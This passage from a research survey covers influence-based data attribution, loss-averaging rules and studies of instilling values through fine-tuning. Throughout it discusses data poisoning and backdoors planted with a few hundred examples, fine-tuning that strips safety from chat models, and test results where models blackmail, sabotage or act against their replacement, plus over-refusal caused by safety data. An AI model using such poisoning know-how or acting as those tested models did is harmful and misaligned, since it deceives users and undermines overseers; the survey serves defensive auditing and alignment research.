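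Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern throughout a training run in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, their paper on a method for weighting training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. Gradient norm correlated negatively with response length on all four datasets they measured, and they too normalised the gradients. Gradient directions changed substantially in the first steps and then settled, so an audit that has only late checkpoints may miss the most distinctive part of training.

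Normalising does not remove every link between influence and length. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, measured influence with cosine similarity and compared it with the length of the test answers rather than the training responses. Tasks with shorter answers received higher average influence, with a correlation of −0.769 across six of their seven tasks. They left out the seventh, IFEval, because it broke the pattern. With only six points, that correlation is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Across individual test questions it was only −0.083, so length is at most part of the explanation.

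Dai and colleagues' method, BIDS, normalises the influence scores for each test question by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then repeatedly adds the example that most helps the test question the current selection serves worst. Trained on 10 per cent of the data, Llama-3-8B averaged 46.0 on seven benchmarks with BIDS selection, 44.9 with random selection and 44.4 with LESS.

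The BIDS normalisation does not affect an audit of one test output, because it shifts and rescales every training example's score in the same way, which keeps the examples in the same order. Cosine similarity can change the order, because it divides each example's score by a different norm.

### Useful data and data that shaped the model

The preference for short examples is a flaw when selecting training data, but it may be accurate in an audit. If the trainer used the example mean, short responses did tend to produce larger updates, and dividing by the norm hides this. Xia and colleagues write that the length effect "is not a failure of the influence formulation". They see it as a reason to select individual tokens, because only some of the gradients in a response help the target task.

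Their formula for larger batches gives every example the same factor of $1/B$, where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. This factor does not affect the ranking, but only because the formula already assumes an example mean. Under another rule, the auditor has to include the coefficient $c_i$ that the trainer gave each token of example $i$. For plain gradient descent, the example's estimated contribution to reducing the test loss in one step is

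$$\eta_t\,c_i\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}g_{i,k},\;g'\right\rangle$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient of its $k$-th token and $g'$ is the test gradient. Under the token mean, $c_i$ is one over the number of supervised tokens in the batch, so the auditor should use summed gradients. Under the example mean, it is $1/(Bn_i)$, which turns the sum into an average. The weight formulas give the coefficients for the other rules.

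Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another 1,000. Every token gradient has a component of 0.1 along the test gradient, which has length 1, and an uncorrelated component of length 1 at right angles to it. The scores, leaving out factors that both responses share, are then:

| Score | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient, for a trainer who used the example mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
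| Gradient divided by $\sqrt n$, for square-root weighting | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Summed gradient, for the token mean | 1 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Cosine similarity is about three times higher for the longer response, a ratio that matches none of the three rules. It measures how consistently a response points towards the test behaviour, not how far the response moved the model.

The two averaged gradients get the same score here because the uncorrelated part is exactly at right angles to the test gradient. With real data, some of that part falls along the test gradient by chance, and averaging removes less of it from short responses. The scores of short responses therefore vary more in both directions, so short responses are overrepresented in the top 5 per cent even if they have the same average influence as long ones.

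Studies of data selection usually test whether the selected data improves a model. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) attributes this partly to the compute needed to retrain a model with individual examples removed. A high benchmark score shows that the selection was useful, but it is only indirect evidence of which examples influenced an already trained model.

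Cosine similarity can also reflect format more than subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four lettered options and structured data. After a correction for noise, the cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format and near zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data that LESS selected for MMLU as in the pool it came from.

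Xia and colleagues had argued that their method finds shared reasoning skills, citing a Bengali question for which it selected a similar question-answering example in English. The format experiment is stronger evidence because it varies format and task separately. An auditor searching for the source of a one-line hotel recommendation may therefore find mostly other one-line replies. Comparing the suspicious examples with harmless ones of the same length and format would help separate the two explanations.

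### Easy tokens and learned tokens

Token counts can also misstate how much a source contributes to the gradient. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on about 500,000 mathematics problems with solutions by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 55 per cent of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training and about 75 per cent did after. The high-loss tokens were often words that begin a new line of thought, such as "Perhaps" and "Another".

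A token with a loss of 0.1 has a predicted probability of 0.905, so the gradient on its score is about 0.095 in size. Suppose the easy 75 per cent of tokens have an average gradient size of 0.03 and the rest average 0.5. The easy tokens have three quarters of the weight under the token mean but contribute only 15 per cent of the summed gradient sizes.

The proportion of easy tokens also varies between sources. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones, although both sets answered the same problems correctly. Equal numbers of tokens from the two sets would have equal weight under the token mean, but the gpt-oss tokens would probably contribute more of the gradient. Models trained on the gpt-oss solutions also scored 4.8 to 21.0 points higher on average across five benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the more direct reasoning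 in those solutions, so the higher scores do not show that a larger gradient is better.

An auditor can get a first measure of gradient size from the output layer with little compute. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) shows that a token's gradient there is the outer product of the error in the predicted probabilities and the model's internal representation at that position. The gradient's norm is the product of the norms of these two vectors, so an auditor can compute it after a forward pass, without the more computationally demanding backward pass. This measure leaves out the other layers and does not measure alignment with a test behaviour.

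Timing matters too, because the gradient of a successful poison fades as the model learns it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, address this by measuring a different loss, the negative log-odds:

$$\ell_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{nlo}}$$

Using log-odds removes the factor of $1-p$ from the gradient of cross-entropy, $\ell_{\text{CE}}$.

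Yu and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one setting, each fact appeared in 50 documents, and the dataset contained misleading documents that resembled the test questions. Ranking documents by the ordinary dot product recovered 1 per cent of the correct documents. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens recovered 30 per cent, using log-odds recovered 35 per cent, and combining the two recovered all of them.

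The combined method is well suited to finding where a known behaviour came from, but it doesn't measure how much each document changed the model. The real update included the factor of $1-p$ and the low-scoring tokens. With log-odds, a token that the model already predicted well before fine-tuning can score highly even though training on it changed the model almost not at all. Using the ordinary loss at several checkpoints, including one near the start, better reflects what happened during training.

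### Tests against retraining

The standard test of influence estimates is the linear datamodeling score. As *FrED* (2026) describes it, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, add up the estimated influence of the examples in each subset, and check whether the totals rank the models' actual outputs correctly. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data.

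That design is poorly suited to small groups. If ten examples together produce a backdoor, a random half of the data omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so the chance that at least one of 100 subsets omits the whole group is only about 9 per cent. A method could therefore score well on this test without ever being checked on what happens when the group is missing.

Removing chosen data is more direct. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that teach a model grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used influence functions to rank the sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences and retrained. For every phenomenon and all five starting models, accuracy fell further than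 it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12.

The effect was also specific, since removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. These results show that influence estimates can identify data with a real effect. But the models were trained from scratch, and 60,000 sentences are 2.5 per cent of the corpus. Estimates can work well on a group that large even if they are wrong about many individual sentences.

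*Under the Influence* tests whether high influence scores identify the right kind of data. The researchers removed every training example with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained models with and without those examples to confirm where the models had learned the property. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed examples highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and the size of the model. An auditor who reads only the top-ranked examples may therefore find related text but miss the examples that taught the model the property.

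Single-example tests pose a different difficulty because the effect of one example can be smaller than the variation between training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a careful test on GPT2-small, a 2019 language model. The test removes 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time, measures the effect on 487 test queries and averages over several seeds. The paired runs with and without an example share the same starting weights and data order. Only the removed example's batch changes, from eight examples to seven.

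Removing an example can change the weight of the examples that remain. Suppose a batch has 4,400 supervised tokens, 2,000 of them from the removed example. Under the token mean, the coefficient of every other token rises from 1/4,400 to 1/2,400, an increase of 83 per cent. To isolate the example's own effect, a trainer can set its loss to zero and keep the old divisor. Deleting the example and recalculating the divisor shows what would have happened if it had never been in the dataset. An auditor should state which test was run.

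When examples are redundant, leave-one-out scores can be close to zero for every one of them, which understates their combined effect. One-step estimates add the examples' contributions together and may overstate that effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) warns that groups of examples can have joint effects that individual scores do not reveal. In the invented-facts experiment, TRAK, a widely used method, recovered about 90 per cent of the correct documents when a fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when it was spread over 50.

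Direct evidence is weakest for groups of ten to a few hundred fine-tuning examples, the sizes that matter most in poisoning. A high influence score is a good reason to test a group by retraining without it, but a low score does not show that the group is harmless.

### An illustrative audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on three sources, and the model starts recommending one travel vendor's hotels. The published recipe specifies a token mean, but the training code averages the loss within each micro-batch of four examples and then averages those results. The figures in this example are invented, but real software has had this fault. The last column gives the expected weight if the trainer groups examples at random.

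| Source | Examples | Supervised tokens per example | Share of examples | Share of supervised tokens | Weight under the rule actually run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 2,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 75.4% | 49.8% |
| General chat | 7,800 | 250 | 78% | 24.5% | 50.1% |
| Travel vendor | 200 | 20 | 2% | 0.05% | 0.13% |

An auditor who relied on the recipe would overstate the weight of mathematics by 50 per cent and understate the weight of the vendor's data by a factor of 2.6. If memory limits had forced the company to use micro-batches of one example, the vendor's data would have had 2 per cent of the weight, 40 times its share of the tokens.

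The next step is to measure gradients at several checkpoints from the run. Suppose the average gradient size per token is 0.08 for mathematics, 0.25 for chat and 0.60 for the vendor's replies. If we multiply these sizes by the weights and ignore direction, mathematics contributes 24 per cent of the total, chat 76 per cent and the vendor's replies 0.5 per cent, so the replies still look unimportant.

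This changes when the auditor accounts for gradient direction by computing a test gradient for responses that recommend the vendor's hotels. If the average cosine with that gradient is 0.3 for the vendor's token gradients, 0.001 for chat's and zero for mathematics', the vendor's data supplies about 65 per cent of the estimated push towards those recommendations. To check whether this only reflects a match in format, the auditor would score short travel replies that recommend other hotels.

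A removal test then measures the behavioural effect. The company retrains once without the vendor's 200 examples and, as a control, once without 200 short chat replies. Suppose the model recommends the vendor's hotels in 30 per cent of test answers after the original training, 4 per cent without the vendor's data and 29 per cent without the chat replies. The vendor's data accounts for 26 percentage points. If the rate instead stayed near 30 per cent without the vendor's data, the auditor should search the chat data for similar recommendations and remove both groups together before concluding that the vendor's data had no effect. The company should run each condition with several seeds.

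The gradient and removal tests require more information than the settings that determine the weights. The full list is:

| What the company must provide | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Loss code, including any custom function, and library versions | Finding the averaging rule that actually ran |
| Micro-batch size, number of devices, accumulation steps, packing method and data order | Working out which examples shared a divisor |
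| Prompt masking, chat template, tokeniser and length limit | Counting the supervised tokens |
| Number of epochs and sampling rate for each source | Counting how often the model saw each example |
| Learning rate schedule, optimiser settings and clipping limit | Converting gradients into parameter updates |
| Checkpoints from early, middle and late training, with the optimiser's running averages | Estimating influence during the actual run |
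| Starting model, trainable parameters and random seeds | Repeating the training with data removed |

The auditor can check the averaging rule by running a small batch of responses with different lengths through the loss code and differentiating the final loss with respect to each token's loss, which gives that token's coefficient. The check should use the same number of devices and accumulation steps as the real run, because some faults appear only when the software combines several micro-batches.

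Companies could make this much easier by logging each example's identifier, its number of supervised tokens and its coefficient at every update. For the dataset above, that would be 10,000 short records per epoch.

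## Training studies that instil values with small datasets

A developer who wants a model to be honest or to refuse dangerous requests has much the same task as an attacker, because both must use a limited number of examples to change how the model behaves in far more conversations. Published attempts have used anywhere from 80 examples to several billion tokens. They show how much data was enough and what kind worked, but none appears to have compared averaging rules, so the effect of the rule has to be inferred from the formulas.

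### Early results

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 question-and-answer pairs. A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long, to fit positions the researchers had chosen, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty. The researchers fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Human raters judged that the values-trained models matched the chosen positions better than the base or control models did, with the largest gain in the largest models. On questions about terrorism, however, the average rating rose only from 3.26 to 3.47 out of 5. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the models were not simply repeating training answers. Most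 capability scores stayed within 1 per cent of the base model's, but new biases appeared, such as a link between women and the word "tomboy".

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. Only 13 of the training prompts were malicious or toxic to some degree, yet the model responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

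In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models on ordinary instruction data plus a few hundred safety demonstrations, which made up about 3 per cent of the total. The models became substantially safer and lost little capability on standard benchmarks. However, models trained on too much safety data refused harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

In PALMS and LIMA, the curated examples were the entire fine-tuning set, so they had all the weight under every averaging rule. Only Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples shared the weight with other data.

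### Characters, reasons and constitutions

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts in character, and preference training on about 6 million tokens taught the smaller model to favour those answers over its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 replies to ten questions about its values and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The last step was one epoch of SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens in total.

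One test checked whether the persona would persist after an ordinary start to a conversation. The original model wrote the first reply, the trained model continued, and a classifier tried to identify the persona. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after preference training alone and 0.95 after both stages. The trained personas also held up better than those set by system prompts when users told the model to stop role-playing. But the gain from the second stage could come from the content of the self-written data or from 8 million more tokens of training in character, and the robustness tests used hostile prompts instead of further fine-tuning.

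Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written account of the values it intends them to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes this account as crucial to the training process. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of data instils such values. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action, such as blackmail or sabotage, in fictional dilemmas where doing so would serve its goals.

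| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least similar to the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no actions, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large. They also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so differences in the number of transcripts don't explain the gap.

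They also trained a base model on documents in the style of pretraining text that discussed the constitution or told stories about admirable AI systems. A large set of these documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

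Training on documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by loyalty to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

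In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, then on simple conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour. Harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. With the documents, the models reached a given score with 10 to 60 times less conversation data. That estimate comes from one seed, and for Qwen3-32B the advantage disappeared once there was enough data with written-out reasoning.

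### Whether the values last

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations made up only about 1 per cent of the text, though this was still about 5.5 billion tokens. Asked to choose between two actions, this model picked the misaligned one 9 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for a model trained without the documents. On questions that no document had been written to match, the rates were 6 and 40 per cent. Both models then went through the same SFT, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same preference training. Afterwards, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9 and 34 per cent, so a difference remained.

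OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result with documents from the same collection. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of these documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. The benefit was smaller but still visible on Tice and colleagues' questions, and it had largely disappeared in tests of realistic conversations and of software agents.

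Anthropic's results are encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and those that had trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage over the others. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The two laboratories also used different documents, and Anthropic's described the character of the model it was training. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters. The evidence that instilled values persist is good when later training supports them, but weak when it neither supports nor opposes them.

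Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and fine-tuning on documents improved results on most of them. Early versions trained on documents could list the intended traits but did not reliably act on them, so testing whether a model can recite its values is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

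### What the studies state about the loss

Most of these studies give token counts but leave out the settings that determine the data's weight in the loss. In their main descriptions of training, Tice, Maiya, Kutasov, Li and their colleagues, as well as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, don't specify the averaging rule, the packing method or whether the loss included prompts.

PALMS gives more detail, although Solaiman and Dennison don't say how they averaged the loss. They gave prompt tokens a weight of 0.1 and response tokens a weight of 1, and trained for two epochs "without packing". That phrase is ambiguous because they define packing as adding padding when an example does not fit, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning.

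Maiya and colleagues used OpenRLHF for *Open Character Training*. It is one of the frameworks with the mean-of-means fault, which may have affected their training. Suppose the self-descriptions averaged 500 tokens and the conversations 1,500, which fits the reported total of 8 million. The conversations would have 37.5 per cent of the weight under a token mean, but only 17 per cent if each device processed one transcript at a time. The difference might matter because Maiya and colleagues credit the conversations with adding variety.

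In several of these studies, the value data had its own training stage. In such a stage, the averaging rule affects how weight is divided among the value examples but not their total share, and how far the model moves depends on the number and size of the updates. The rule has more effect when a developer mixes value data with other training data.

### How averaging would change a mixture

Value data comes in very different lengths. A refusal may take 20 tokens, while the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* averaged about 2,500. Suppose a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples contains 300 refusals of 20 tokens, 100 reasoned answers to ethical questions of 1,200 tokens, and 9,600 ordinary responses of 300 tokens. The weight shares would be:

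| Rule | Brief refusals | Reasoned answers | Ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 0.2% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Square-root weighting | 0.8% | 2.0% | 97.2% |
| Example mean | 3.0% | 1.0% | 96.0% |

Switching from the example mean to the token mean cuts the weight of the refusals by a factor of 15 and quadruples the weight of the reasoned answers. A developer who adopts long explanations because they generalise better, and also switches to a token mean, would therefore increase the explanations' influence in two ways.

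The averaging rule could also affect over-refusal. Suppose that among training prompts of some borderline kind, 10 per cent have a 20-token refusal and 90 per cent have a 400-token answer. If a model can't tell these prompts apart, its best fit is to begin a refusal 10 per cent of the time under the token mean, 33 per cent under square-root weighting and 69 per cent under the example mean, for the same reason as in the earlier example with "Yes" and "That". Bianchi and colleagues attribute exaggerated refusals to too much safety data, but by this calculation a change of averaging rule could produce them with the same amount of data. Nobody appears to have tested this.

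### The first few tokens

That calculation depends on the opening of the response, where safety training seems to have most of its effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models. The probabilities the two assigned to a harmful answer differed much more over the first few tokens than over the rest. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. A base Llama-2-7B model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

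A chat model trained to be safe can lose that safety quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates of 64 examples each, or about four passes through the data. The losses and gradients were largest at the first few token positions of the answers.

Length-based averaging rules give every token in a response the same weight, regardless of position. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal of 325 tokens, so its first five tokens have 1.5 per cent of the example's weight under any of these rules. In a 20-token refusal, the first five have 25 per cent.

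Qi and colleagues also designed a loss that does depend on position. It multiplies the gradient of each token by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{current}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the two probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning and the model as it now stands. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, its multiplier falls to 0.02 at the third position but only to 0.89 at the thirtieth.

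With this loss, the attack with 100 harmful examples produced harmful answers to 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation dataset had raised the share of harmful answers to 23.4 per cent, and the new loss kept it at 3.2 per cent with almost the same summarisation score. On mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy was about four points lower with the new loss.

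Later work mostly accepts the pattern but disputes its cause or whether it is inevitable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to gradients that concentrate at early positions in both SFT and preference training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to language models' tendency to continue as they have begun, and warns of weaknesses beyond attacks on the opening words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* defines safety tokens by vocabulary instead of position, as the 50 words whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base model.

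There is also evidence that models contain information about harm that their behaviour doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and found a clear internal signal of harm, which grew stronger further into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before making a decision. The change from training then spreads across the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. So the concentration of this change on opening tokens depends at least partly on how the training responses are written, and developers can shift it by writing them differently.

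### Repeating, weighting or training last

A developer who wants a small subset to have more influence can repeat it, give it a larger loss coefficient or train on it last. No study has compared all three methods on the same data.

Repetition is the simplest way to increase a small subset's influence. Zhou and colleagues trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples for up to 15 epochs, and answer quality kept improving even as perplexity on held-out text rose, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Solaiman and Dennison chose two epochs after internal experiments. The poisoning experiments with German answers suggest that the benefit of repetition is limited, since Gemma learned far more from extra examples than from extra passes through the old ones. Repetition also reinforces the subset's accidental habits along with its values.

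Weighting the loss gives a small dataset more influence without the extra computation of repeating its examples. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "recovery" examples, half of which, on average, began with part of a harmful answer before turning to a refusal. They trained on these together with ordinary instructions, using a loss that weighted the recovery examples at 0.2 and the ordinary ones at 0.8, regardless of the size of either set. Without weighting, a developer would need about ten copies of each recovery example to get the same share against 10,000 ordinary examples of equal length. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and the model's win rate on ordinary requests fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

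This is the clearest case of a small value dataset with a deliberately large weight. But the main experiment used a single coefficient, so it can't separate the benefit of the weight from that of the unusual examples. The recovered model withstood further fine-tuning on harmless data better than before, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Training on value data last has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the final 10 per cent of base training gave most of the benefit. Placing value data late also leaves less subsequent training to overwrite what the model learned from it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which additional fine-tuning rapidly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust.

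However, Google DeepMind found that training on synthetic value data alone in a final stage was much more likely to cause strange collapses in behaviour than mixing that data with ordinary fine-tuning examples. The value data contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools. In safety tests, a failure to use a tool could be mistaken for a principled refusal. Value data at the very end of a stage may also have little effect if the learning rate has become tiny, as in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. NVIDIA's two-stage recipe for Nemotron 3 Super combines ordering with weighting, but it was meant to restore a skill rather than teach a value.

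On this evidence, a developer should keep value data in the final mixture alongside ordinary data, and write new examples before repeating old ones. Giving the value data extra weight is most useful when the averaging rule has made its share of the loss too small.

### Does weight matter if the data is good?

Arguably, the quality and breadth of value data matter much more than their weight in the loss. *Teaching Claude Why* provides the best evidence for this. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, harmful actions rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. Solaiman and Dennison found something similar on a smaller scale. A model trained on their first dataset, which one of the researchers wrote, gave worse and more biased answers than one trained on the professional writer's dataset. In LIMA's experiments with a smaller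 model, more varied prompts and better responses helped, while many more examples of the same kind did not.

Breadth also prevents a model from applying a value indiscriminately. Google DeepMind wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each looked sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool to find recurring patterns in a dataset. When they removed responses that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, the trained model's use of such openings fell from 52 to 41 per cent. A pattern like this can be invisible in any single example, and giving the subset more weight would strengthen it.

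Still, the comparisons behind the objection hold weight roughly constant, so they don't show that weight is unimportant, only that better data works better at a given weight. In the housing-law experiment, the model learned the same answers much better once they had a larger share of the weight. A model could likewise learn poorly from good value data if it consisted of short replies in a mixture full of long reasoning traces. Effort is probably better spent on quality, since it can change results by a factor of 19 and there is no comparable result for weight in training values. But checking the weight takes minutes, and months of careful writing might be wasted if the data has only 0.2 per cent of it.

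### How far the symmetry with poisoning goes

Methods that make it easy to instil good values should work for bad ones too. *Open Character Training* supports this, because it produced both its loving persona and its malicious one with the same pipeline and roughly the same amount of data. The malicious Llama gave subtler bad advice than models with emergent misalignment usually do. In the cheese experiment, too, the documents determined which of two values the model learned, and they worked equally well for both. *Open Character Training* averages its main robustness scores over all 11 personas, so these scores don't show whether the malicious persona was as firmly established as the others.

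Tice and colleagues tested the symmetry more directly and found that it did not hold. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, while a similar number about badly behaved AI raised them only to 51 per cent. Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent, so the model trained on the bad examples had not learned to prefer misaligned actions. On questions without matching documents, the bad examples had no effect. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the model with no added documents. OpenAI also found that, on several tests, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved as well as one trained on documents about aligned AI, or better. One possible explanation is that descriptions of bad behaviour help a model recognise what later training discourages.

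These results concern documents that describe AI systems. Direct demonstrations of harmful behaviour are far more effective, as Qi and colleagues found with 100 examples, and with demonstrations the attacker may have an easier task than the developer. A backdoor has to work only after its trigger, where no clean example contradicts it, whereas a value has to hold in every conversation, including those where ordinary training data rewards something else. A few hundred examples are enough to plant a backdoor, but that number is a poor guide to how many a developer needs to make a model honest.
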